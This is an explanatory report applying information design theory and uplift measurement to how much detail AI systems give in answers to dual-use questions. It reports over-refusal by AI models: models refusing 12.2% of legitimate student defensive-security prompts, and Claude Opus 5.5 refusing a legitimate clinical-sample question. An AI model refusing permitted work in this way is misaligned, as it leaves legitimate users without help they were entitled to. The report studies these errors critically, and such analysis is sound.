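# Graded levels of detail in answers to dual-use questions: information design theory and the evidence on uplift

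## Dual-use questions and why detail matters

A dual-use question is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The term "dual-use" first described goods with civilian and military uses, and people now also apply it to knowledge, such as how a virus spreads, how malicious software hides on a computer, or which household chemicals are dangerous together. Students, doctors and security staff ask such questions constantly, and occasionally someone who means harm asks them too. Teachers, librarians and journal editors have long had to decide how much to tell. AI chatbots face the same decision many times a day, usually with no way to check who is asking, and their developers have to set a general rule in advance.

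That rule can offer more options than answering or refusing. Answers range in level of detail, meaning how specific and directly usable they are, from a general explanation to full instructions. An answer in between can keep the general content and leave out the operational detail, the specifics that let a reader carry out a task instead of only understanding it.

### The owner, the locksmith and the burglar

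The master-keyed locks used in many colleges and office buildings are a harmless example. Each door has its own key, and a single master key opens all of them. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, the computer-security researcher Blaze (2003) described rediscovering a weakness in most of these systems that lets a person with one ordinary key work out the master key.

Suppose someone asks how a particular class of lock fails. The same question, in the same words, could come from a building's owner deciding whether to change the locks, a locksmith who has to test a customer's system, or a burglar.

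The answerer can explain the method in full, refuse, or give a coarser answer, such as that a person with one key can often work out the master key, that some designs resist this, and that a supplier can say which design a building has. Coarsening means replacing a specific answer with a true but less specific one, so a deliberately wrong or misleading answer doesn't count. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, a model may help with part of a task but should make clear that it is holding something back.

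OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) also emphasizes detail, defining a dual-use prompt as "seemingly legitimate, but could be harmful depending on operational detail". It uses the term "safe-completion" for an answer that helps as far as the safety policy permits. Such an answer may describe car thieves' methods, for example, but only in broad terms.

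The coarser answer gives the owner enough information to decide whether to call the supplier. It helps the locksmith much less, since the locksmith needs nearly the same detail as the burglar, and the burglar learns from it that there is something worth looking for.

### Two ways to be wrong

When an answerer cannot tell these people apart, a full answer risks helping a misuser, and a refusal fails any legitimate user who asks. A less detailed answer can do both, because it may give a capable burglar enough information and a locksmith too little.

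More scrutiny does not always reveal a user's intent. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic disrupted several cases in which scientists' biological research could have aided weapons development, but could not determine whether the purpose was legitimate.

Anthropic therefore asks its models to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to pick the best response to all of them. That choice depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of senders who mean ill. Some requests are so dangerous that a model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. A model can answer other requests even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. Anthropic also warns against treating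 an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

People argued over locks in these terms long before computers. When the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs lectured in London in January 1852, the chairman asked the audience whether, as a matter of policy, Hobbs should explain how to pick one well-known make of lock. An overwhelming majority said yes, according to *Society of Arts*, The Spectator's report of the evening. The *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) contains the classic argument for openness, that rogues "already know much more than we can teach them".

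If that is right, secrecy mainly harms honest people. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2003) made this case about Blaze's discovery. He wrote that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, while the customers who bought the locks had not. Better designs sold poorly because buyers did not understand the risk, and some might have given up master keys altogether had they known. The argument is strong for an old weakness that thieves already know about, but less convincing for a new one that no attacker has found yet.

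Refusals can harm computer defenders in a similar way. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them, and 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a computer more difficult to break into). The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The researchers also counted generic guidance without actionable detail as a refusal, so some of the "refusals" were coarser answers. The difference may be slight for a defender in the middle of an attack, but it matters when judging whether coarser answers are better than refusals.

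The two errors also differ in how their harm is distributed. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argued that defensive value builds up across a wide population of legitimate users, whereas a small fraction of attacks accounts for a disproportionate share of the harm. The number of mistakes of each kind is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do. Whether mildly inconveniencing a hundred administrators is worse than assisting one intruder depends on what the intruder could do with the answer and what he could have done without it.

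### Uplift is a comparison

That last quantity has a name. Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with a source of help, compared with what they could do without it. In a trial that records success or failure, the simplest measure is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with help − success rate without it

Suppose 80 of 100 people finish a task with an AI assistant. This absolute success rate does not by itself measure uplift, which also depends on how many would have finished without the assistant. The assistant added two percentage points if 78 would have finished anyway, but 70 if only 10 would have. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly completed the laboratory protocol, so success among assisted volunteers could not by itself have demonstrated uplift.

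"Without help" also needs a precise definition. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, the comparison group in such studies often has basic internet access. Those studies then measure the gain over web search, which can be much smaller than the gain over having no outside information. The measured gain shrinks further if members of the comparison group secretly use a commercial chatbot outside study hours.

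Even a well-defined gain can look large or small according to how one reports it. Here are three invented tasks:

| Task | Success without help | Success with help | Gain in points | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 80% | 5 | 1.07 | 50 |
| Hard | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |

Help adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success on the easy and hard tasks, though "six times as likely" on the hard task sounds far more alarming than "7% more likely" on the easy one. Help multiplies the chance of success by the same factor on the hard and very hard tasks, but it produces ten times as many extra successes on the hard one. The natural way to estimate additional harm is to multiply the gain in percentage points by the number of attempts and the damage each success would do.

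Ratios are useful mainly when a project has many steps. If a project has five independent steps, all necessary, and help raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of finishing the project rises from about 3.1% to 7.8%. The gain is ten percentage points at each step but less than five overall, while the ratio grows from 1.2 per step to about 2.5 overall. But ratios are sensitive to small changes when the baseline is low. If 6 of 100 helped participants succeed and 1 of 100 unhelped participants does, the ratio is 6. One more success in the unhelped group would cut the ratio to 3 but reduce the gain only from five points to four.

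The same split appears in real refusal data. Campbell and colleagues reported that the models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of prompts without them, a difference of 19 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.7. If these two groups make up the whole set, the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about one prompt in twenty contained such a word, and that roughly seven in eight refusals were of prompts without one.

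Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a RAND paper uses the term for any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whose performance it describes, on what task, and compared with what alternative.

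Angry locksmiths wrote to tell Blaze that everyone already knew about the weakness, and also that it was much too dangerous to publish. He called the letters self-cancelling, which they are if both claims concern the same people, but both can hold for different people. A curious tenant who has never heard of the trick might gain a good deal from reading about it, even though an experienced burglar who already knows it gains nothing.

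The alternative also changes over time. Linder and colleagues observed that answering technically simple requests may add little to what an internet search already provides, and the comparison should now include other AI models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in which a molecular biologist put one question about preparing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but an earlier Claude model and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered. Claude Opus 5.5's response was over-refusal, since the request was legitimate and safe to answer, and it would hardly have slowed a misuser. The test used only one prompt, however. Reasoning from availability can also mislead. If every provider answers because the others would, each one's contribution looks negligible even though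 together they supply all the information.

### What detail carries, and what it cannot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogued such hazards but expressly did not compare their harms with the benefits of the same information.

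Three of his categories apply to coarsening. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs because "the details can be figured out". An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent possibility, even one already in print, because an adversary would otherwise have to search for it among countless options. Leaving out operational detail addresses the data hazard but still conveys the idea, and a conspicuous omission may even draw attention to it. This is one reason for caution about general answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found that high-level answers on risky topics are not reliably safe.

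Sometimes legitimate users need only the general idea. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but they said that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses, and they urged a faster move to those standards. A company that runs vulnerable systems can act on that without knowing how the attack works. Would-be attackers also learned from the announcement that the weaknesses exist. The companies evidently judged that the benefit to defenders justified this risk, though they also acknowledged that other laboratories are advancing.

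Even a detailed answer is also limited to explicit knowledge, which can be put into words, diagrams or numbers. Tacit skill comes from practice, and the people who have it often cannot explain it. A locksmith can feel things in a lock that no manual describes, so someone who has read a perfect account of the lock's weakness may still fail to open it. Where tacit skill is the main obstacle, full instructions give a novice (a person with little or no training in the field) less uplift than their detail suggests, and withholding them prevents correspondingly less harm.

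Researchers disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warned that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can overcome such a barrier, but not how many others tried and failed, and chemistry requires different skills from growing viruses. Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit" covers. Some laboratory know-how is merely unwritten, and an assistant that answers follow-up questions might supply it, but some comes only with practice. Researchers can't tell how much of each kind there is by reading an assistant's answers, so they have had novices carry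 out tasks in real laboratories.

### Choosing the rule in advance

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the sender, should choose a rule for what to tell another, the receiver, who then acts in their own interests. A developer that sets levels of detail is roughly in the sender's position. It fixes the rule first, the same rule applies to honest and dishonest askers, and each does the best they can with the answer they get. The next sections cover the theory and the test of whether a coarser answer separates legitimate use from misuse at all. Later sections cover the practical steps: writing the levels down and training a model to keep to them, checking what legitimate users lose when answers are partial, deciding who gets which level, and checking whether the withheld part stays withheld. The report then compares the theory with evidence from trials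 of uplift in biology and cyber operations.

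## Information design: how a sender chooses what a receiver learns

The standard example in information design is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, facing a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor must honestly report everything he finds, but he decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that he can win convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge believes that only 30% of defendants are guilty and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

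### The parts of the model

There is one sender and one receiver, and events run in this order:

1. Both start with the same prior belief μ₀ about the state of the world ω, the unknown fact that matters for the receiver's decision.
2. The sender chooses a signal π, a rule that fixes the probability π(s|ω) of sending each message s in each state ω. The receiver sees the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it later.
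3. The state takes its value, and the receiver gets a message drawn according to the rule.
4. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule: μₛ(ω) = π(s|ω)μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s|ω′)μ₀(ω′), where the sum runs over all states ω′.
5. The receiver takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the updated belief. If two actions tie, she takes the one the sender prefers.

The sender's and receiver's payoffs each depend on the action and the state, and the two parties may want different things. The sender makes no payments or threats, so he can influence the receiver only through information. He need not know the state himself. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who does not know what a patient has but can choose how precise a diagnostic test to run.

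Bayes' rule requires the receiver's updated beliefs to average back to her prior, μ₀. If τ(μ) is the probability that she ends up with belief μ, then Σ τ(μ)μ = μ₀. If she expected to be more convinced, on average, after hearing from the sender, she would already be more convinced now. The sender therefore can't raise her average confidence in anything and can only choose how her beliefs spread around the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that he can produce any spread that satisfies this averaging condition.

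### The prosecutor's best investigation

The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

With no evidence the judge always acquits. With an investigation that reveals everything she convicts the guilty, 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it produces these results:

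| | Incriminating message | Exonerating message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

After an incriminating message, the judge's belief in guilt is 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough to convict. She receives such a message, and so convicts, with probability 0.6. After an exonerating message, her belief is 0. The average of these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each message, equals the prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

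The prosecutor can't raise the conviction rate any further. If innocent defendants drew the incriminating message more than 3/7 of the time, the judge's belief in guilt after seeing it would drop below 0.5, and the judge would acquit everybody. The prosecutor also wouldn't want any guilty defendant to draw the exonerating message, because he would lose a conviction and the incriminating message would become less convincing.

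The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She is right about 70 defendants without it, because she acquits everyone and 70 are innocent, and she is right about 70 with it, because she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. The value of information is how much better a person's best decision does with a signal than without it. For the judge that value is zero, although the signal changes her verdict in most cases.

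### Finding the best signal from a graph

A general method works in cases where trial and error would not. Let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. In the courtroom example, v̂ is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. Suppose a straight line joins two points on the graph of v̂, one on either side of the prior. A signal that leaves the receiver with one of those two beliefs gives the sender an average payoff equal to the line's height at the prior.

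The sender's best payoff is therefore the highest point he can reach by mixing points on the graph in this way. Economists write it V(μ₀), where V is the concave closure of v̂, the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v̂. The sender gains from sending information exactly when V(μ₀) > v̂(μ₀). In the courtroom example, the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) gives V(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5, so V(0.3) = 0.6. This method, called concavification, goes back to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes.

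The shape of v̂ also determines whether a partial answer is worth giving. The sender does best by revealing nothing if v̂ is concave and everything if it is convex. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, one of these two extremes is always best. A politician wants to set policy at the social optimum ω, while a lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed policy that the lobbyist's clients favor. The lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study when α is above one half and no study when it is below, however extreme ω\* is. A middle level of detail is therefore not always a good compromise between answering fully and refusing. Whether it beats both depends on how people act at each level of belief.

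### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

The judge's case raises the question of when one signal is better than another for its receiver. Suppose a ring holds two brass keys and two steel keys, and exactly one of the four, each equally likely, opens a certain door. One signal identifies the key, and another gives only its metal. Anyone who knows which key it is can work out the metal without learning anything more about the door, so the metal signal is a garbling of the exact one.

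Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone who sees only A's messages could produce B's by merging or randomising them. Formally, π_B(t|ω) = Σ γ(t|s)π_A(s|ω), where the sum runs over A's messages s and the probabilities γ(t|s) do not depend on the state. Kosenko (2021) writes this condition as B = ΓA, where Γ is a "garbling" matrix. Coarsening is garbling that only merges messages. The prosecutor's investigation is a garbling of full disclosure that also randomises, because it relabels three in seven innocent defendants as incriminated.

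Blackwell's theorem states that signal A is worth at least as much as signal B to every decision-maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, if and only if B is a garbling of A. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because anyone who has A can garble it and then act as they would have acted on B. It is harder to prove the converse, that some decision-maker prefers B whenever B is not a garbling of A. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved the easy direction in general but the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

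The theorem ranks signals but does not measure the gap between them, which varies from person to person. Here is the chance of opening the door for people with time to try different numbers of keys:

| | No answer | Metal only | Exact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Two tries | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Four tries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No one does worse with a more specific answer. But naming only the metal, instead of giving the exact answer, halves the first person's chance of success without reducing the others' chances. The next section covers whether the people who lose least are the legitimate ones.

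Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose there is one large key and one small key of each metal. "It is brass" and "it is large" are equally specific, but neither is a garbling of the other. Someone who already knows the metal gains only from learning the size, and vice versa. Someone who gets both answers knows the exact key. Two partial answers that omit different details may therefore each be more useful to different people. Levels of detail can all be ranked only if each lower level merges messages from the one above.

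### What commitment adds

So far the sender has committed to a rule, which most earlier models of communication did not allow. In slides from 2017, Frechette sorts the main models by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender can commit.

Cheap talk consists of messages that are free to send, can't be verified and aren't bound by any rule. A prosecutor in that position would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him and convict nobody. Communication is still possible when the two sides want similar enough things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, a sender who knows a number the receiver cares about divides the possible values into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval contains the true one. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and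 Kandori, 2021) corrects the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

In the usual worked example, the sender sees a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action to match the number, and the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher. The most informative report he can credibly make is whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then chooses 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the reported interval. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those actions, so he has no reason to lie. He would exaggerate any finer report, and the receiver would know it. If he wanted the action to be 0.25 higher or more, he could convey nothing. The report is coarse because the receiver would not trust a finer one, not because the sender wants to withhold something dangerous.

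*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) instead models voluntary disclosure, in which a seller can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If every seller with below-average goods kept quiet, the best of them would gain by speaking up, then the best of those still silent, and so on. This unravelling ends with full disclosure, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything left unsaid. The result requires that the buyer can detect when a seller is withholding something. Otherwise, a seller with bad news can be mistaken for one with no news. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favorable ones.

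The courtroom shows how much these assumptions matter. If the prosecutor knows the truth and can prove it, unravelling gives the judge full information.

| What the prosecutor can do | Share convicted |
|---|---|
| Say anything, with no proof and no binding rule | 0% |
| Prove the truth or stay silent | 30% |
| Commit to any investigation in advance | 60% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender gains at least as much from commitment as from any other form of communication, so the gain under commitment is an upper bound on what a sender can gain when its promises are weaker. A sender can sometimes reach this bound without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs an equilibrium in which the sender shows only the highest-ranked of the results it draws, and the receiver does not know how many it drew. The receiver's beliefs end up with the same distribution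 that a committed sender could have chosen.

Commitment is also closely connected with randomisation. The prosecutor's best investigation may, by chance, treat two innocent defendants differently. If the law allowed only investigations that always give the same message in the same state, he could only reveal everything or nothing, and his best conviction rate would fall to 30%. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, with finitely many states and actions and apart from knife-edge cases, commitment is valuable exactly when the best signal has to randomise. A rule on level of detail normally merges messages without randomising them. If such a rule is the sender's best option, the result suggests that he could keep to it without being forced to. However, the result covers a single receiver whose preferences the sender knows, and a developer facing anonymous users doesn't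 know their preferences.

### Several receivers

With more than one receiver, the sender must also decide whether to tell everyone the same thing. Bergemann and Morris treat each message as a recommended action and require obedience, meaning that each receiver, knowing the rule and her own recommendation, does best by following it. They call a rule that meets this requirement a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The obedience conditions are linear in the rule's probabilities, so the sender can find the best rule by linear programming.

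Their example is a government that wants firms to invest. The state is good or bad with equal probability. In one version, investing pays 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, so an uninformed firm would not invest. The government does best by always recommending investment in the good state and recommending it 55% of the time in the bad one.

Now suppose there are two firms, and each earns an extra 0.1 if both invest. The best rule sends both the same public message, and in the bad state both invest about 72% of the time. If instead each loses 0.05 when both invest, the government should send private messages. In the bad state it tells exactly one firm to invest, so each invests half the time. A firm told to invest knows neither the state nor whether the other will invest.

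The receiver's prior knowledge weakens the sender's influence. Suppose a single firm has its own indication of the state, which is correct with probability q. At q = 0.6 the government's influence is unchanged, because an indication that weak would not alter the firm's decision by itself. At q = 0.8 the government could no longer hold the probability of investment in the good state below about 44%, even if it wanted to. At q = 1 the government has no influence. The experienced burglar from the previous section is near q = 1, and the curious tenant is near q = 0.5.

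Blackwell's theorem holds other people's behavior fixed, so it also fails when receivers affect one another. In a game, more information lets each player make better choices, but it can also make it impossible to sustain outcomes that suited everyone, so players may end up better or worse off. For example, an explanation of how a lock fails can help its owner, but she may still be worse off overall if burglars read it too.

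### Answering questions as information design

Among Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a school with a coarse grading policy is the closest to an AI developer. The school inevitably learns each pupil's exact marks, but it can commit to publishing only broad grades. A developer whose model can provide the details but gives only the general version is in much the same position, and its published policy serves as the commitment.

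The commitment serves a different purpose here, however. A user can often check an instruction by trying it, so credibility matters less than it does in court. A fixed rule mainly prevents inference from silence. If a caretaker talks freely about the keys that don't fit a lock and goes quiet only when someone points at the one that does, the silence reveals the right key. If he instead names only the metal of whichever key someone points at, his answers reveal nothing beyond the metal. Being open about withholding, as Claude's constitution calls for, also lets the user know that something was left out, which Milgrom's buyer must know to draw conclusions from an omission. Those conclusions will be harmless only if the omission doesn't depend on what the true answer is.

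Models also follow policies imperfectly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a related case in which a central bank's report follows the official rule only with some probability. Otherwise, the report contains whatever the country's leader prefers, and the reader cannot tell which has happened. The analogy is loose because a chatbot's lapses tend to favor a persistent user rather than the developer who wrote the rule.

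A how-to question fits the model if the state is which of several actions works, as in the keys example. The developer does not know who is asking, but Kamenica and Gentzkow cover this case by letting the receiver's preferences depend on a characteristic the sender cannot see and averaging v̂ over its possible values. Their graphical method still works, but some of their sharper conclusions about the best signal no longer hold. Bergemann and Morris also consider a sender who asks receivers to report what they privately know. That sender can offer a menu of signals and decide who gets which level of detail.

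The model fits much less well when people lack skill rather than facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow separate persuasion, which changes beliefs, from incentives, which include the "supply of complementary goods". Skill is closer to a good. Suppose the lock is stiff, and a person with the right key and one try opens it 10% of the time. Naming the key raises her chance of success from 2.5% to 10%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. For someone who can work the lock 90% of the time, the same answer raises the chance from 22.5% to 90%, a gain of 67.5 points. An assistant that writes a working program for the user, or finds the mistake in a failed attempt, supplies some of the skill as well as the facts, and a model of beliefs alone leaves out that contribution.

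Real people aren't perfect Bayesians either, and this can make the best signal fragile. The prosecutor's investigation raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.5, the minimum she is assumed to need to convict. If she actually needs 0.6, that investigation produces no convictions, whereas one designed for 0.6 would still have convicted half the defendants. Robertson found the same problem with a loss-averse judge, who gives losses more weight than equal gains. If the prosecutor underestimates her loss aversion, persuasion becomes impossible. Frechette's laboratory experiment examined, among other questions, whether receivers understand the information in a committed signal.

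The ranking of signals relies on weaker assumptions than the exact optimum does, because someone with the specific answer can always ignore the extra detail without using Bayes' rule. But the ranking still assumes that the reader recognises which details to ignore and can list the possible actions. A person who has never heard of a method has no prior belief about it to update, so the model leaves out much of what Bostrom called an idea hazard.

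## Testing whether a coarser answer separates legitimate use from misuse

Blackwell's theorem implies that coarsening an answer never makes it more valuable to a single decision-maker, so the reason to coarsen must be to prevent harm to other people. A coarse answer is better than the full one only if misusers lose much more from the missing detail than legitimate users do, after weighting each group's loss by the group's size and by how much good or harm its success would do.

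### Four states and two kinds of user

The numbers in this example are invented to show the logic. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. A full answer gives the true state, and a coarse answer gives only the pair that contains it, either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. To succeed, a legitimate user needs to choose the right pair, while a misuser must choose the exact state. Each gets one attempt.

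| Chance of success | No answer | Coarse answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user, who needs the pair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Misuser, who needs the exact state | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coarse answer works as well for the legitimate user as the full answer does, and it halves the misuser's chance of success. It is therefore better than the full answer whenever there are any misusers and they do any harm. But compared with no answer, it still raises the misuser's chance of success from 25% to 50%, a third of the 75 percentage points that the full answer would add.

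That remaining uplift matters when the alternative is to refuse. Suppose one asker in 1,000 is a misuser, a successful legitimate use brings a benefit B, and a successful misuse does harm H. Per 1,000 askers, the coarse answer produces 999 × 0.5 = 499.5 more legitimate successes and 0.25 more successful misuses than no answer. It is worth giving only if 0.25H < 499.5B, which means H must be less than 1,998 times B. Above that point refusing is better, even though legitimate users lose nothing from the coarser wording.

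The example also assumes that the misuser has only one attempt. If they can try twice, the coarse answer is all they need, as with the four keys in the previous section, and leaving out the exact state protects nobody. Coarsening gives more protection when a failed attempt is slow, expensive or likely to get the misuser caught.

### When both need the exact state

A defender repairing a flaw may need the exact state just as much as an attacker does. Suppose this is true of all legitimate users, so that both groups succeed with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how detailed the answer is. Among 1,000 askers with one misuser, moving from the coarse answer to the full one adds, on average, 499.5 legitimate successes and 0.5 successful misuses. Full detail is therefore better than the coarse answer only if the harm per successful misuse (H) is less than 999 times the benefit per successful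 legitimate use (B).

Once H exceeds 999B, refusing beats both kinds of answer. Moving from no answer to the coarse one adds 249.75 legitimate successes and 0.25 of a successful misuse, which gives the same threshold. When the two groups need exactly the same thing, the coarse answer is never the best of the three options, except in a tie when H is exactly 999B. The lobbyist in the previous section faced a similar all-or-nothing choice.

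Most real groups of askers probably include both legitimate users who need the exact state and legitimate users who need only the pair. In the next table, the share of legitimate users who need the exact state varies, while one asker in 1,000 is a misuser throughout. The entries give the harm H as a rounded multiple of B.

| Legitimate users who need the exact state | Full answer is best | Coarse answer is best | Refusal is best |
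|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | below 1,998 | above 1,998 |
| 10% | below 100 | 100 to 1,898 | above 1,898 |
| 50% | below 500 | 500 to 1,499 | above 1,499 |
| All | below 999 | never | above 999 |

The range in which a coarse answer is best shrinks from both ends as the groups' needs converge. In general, the full answer beats the coarse one when

H/B < ((1 − m)/m) × (ΔL/ΔM)

where m is the misusers' share of askers, and ΔL and ΔM are the amounts by which the extra detail raises the success rates of legitimate users and misusers. The first factor on the right is the number of legitimate askers per misuser, which is 999 here. The second compares how much the missing detail matters to each group. An answerer who cannot tell the groups apart has little control over the first factor but can influence the second by choosing which details to leave out.

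### One message from many senders

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic instructs Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, which is an informal version of this test. Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

The constitution's two extreme cases imply rough values for H/B, though it gives no formula. If both groups need the same detail, declining because of one potential misuser in a million makes sense only when a successful misuse does at least 999,999 times as much harm as a successful legitimate use does good. That is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, if the typical legitimate asker loses an afternoon when refused. At the other extreme, Claude can help even though most senders mean ill. If 60% do, there are two legitimate askers for every three misusers, and a full answer is still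 worth giving if H is below two-thirds of B.

The passage refers to users who "could" cause harm in one place and users who "wanted" to in another. These groups overlap only partly, since some people who want to cause harm would fail and most people who could cause it never would. The calculation should multiply the number of users who would try by the chance that the answer turns a failed attempt into a successful one.

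In its constitution, Anthropic gives the example of a question about which common household chemicals can combine into a dangerous gas. Most of the 1,000 senders are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find online, so Anthropic considers it probably fine to say which chemicals not to mix and why. It wants more hesitation over a request for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making such gases. This resembles the four-state example, because someone cleaning a bathroom needs to know only which chemicals to keep apart. Instructions would increase a misuser's chances more, and people who ask for them are less likely to have safety in mind. A misuser can still choose the innocent wording, but then gets only the safety information.

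The formula leaves out some of the constitution's reasons. The constitution lists the availability of information elsewhere as a reason to give a potential harm less weight, yet it says that handing over the gas instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere. It also generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that someone else freely chooses to do. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The formula would give both locksmiths the same result if the damage were the same, because it counts only the damage.

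Even the mix of senders is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000, contained requests that violated the company's election integrity policies. Only about 0.51% of the conversations were specifically about elections or voting, so if all the violations fell within that group, the rate there was roughly one in 250. The many-users test requires a different number, the share of misusers among people who send one particular message. Both rates also count policy violations rather than bad intentions, and they rest on only about five conversations (0.002% of 250,000).

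### When disclosure favors defenders

The arithmetic uses assumed values for the benefit, the harm and the two groups' needs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines them, in order to work out when publishing research helps people who would prevent its misuse more than people who would commit it. The paper is about scientific publications, but much of its reasoning also applies to answers.

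Publishing knowledge does not help attackers who could have worked it out alone or heard it from other attackers. It also does not help those who cannot understand it or who lack the other skills and resources that the attack requires. It most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves.

How much detail an answer gives affects which misusers it helps, depending on their skill. Some ready-made attack programs need so little expertise that they help people with hardly any skill. A scientific insight that only a few people in the world could have had can help even experts, because they would not have found it themselves. Once a paper has explained a method, skilled attackers can write the code without help, so publishing the code as well mostly helps the less skilled. Leaving out operational detail therefore works best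 against less skilled misusers who could have followed full instructions.

Defenders gain under similar conditions, but they also need a remedy. Somebody has to work on one, it has to be effective, and it has to reach the people at risk at a bearable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe compared several fields on these points:

- Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws for themselves. Disclosure therefore often favors defense, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare the patch.
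- Blaze's weakness in master-keyed locks had no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys. That is costly for anyone who finds them useful, and someone has to change the locks building by building.
- Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make one does less to protect people from it.
- A design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Publishing such research in the 1960s would have increased the ability of countries such as India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without giving either a matching defense.

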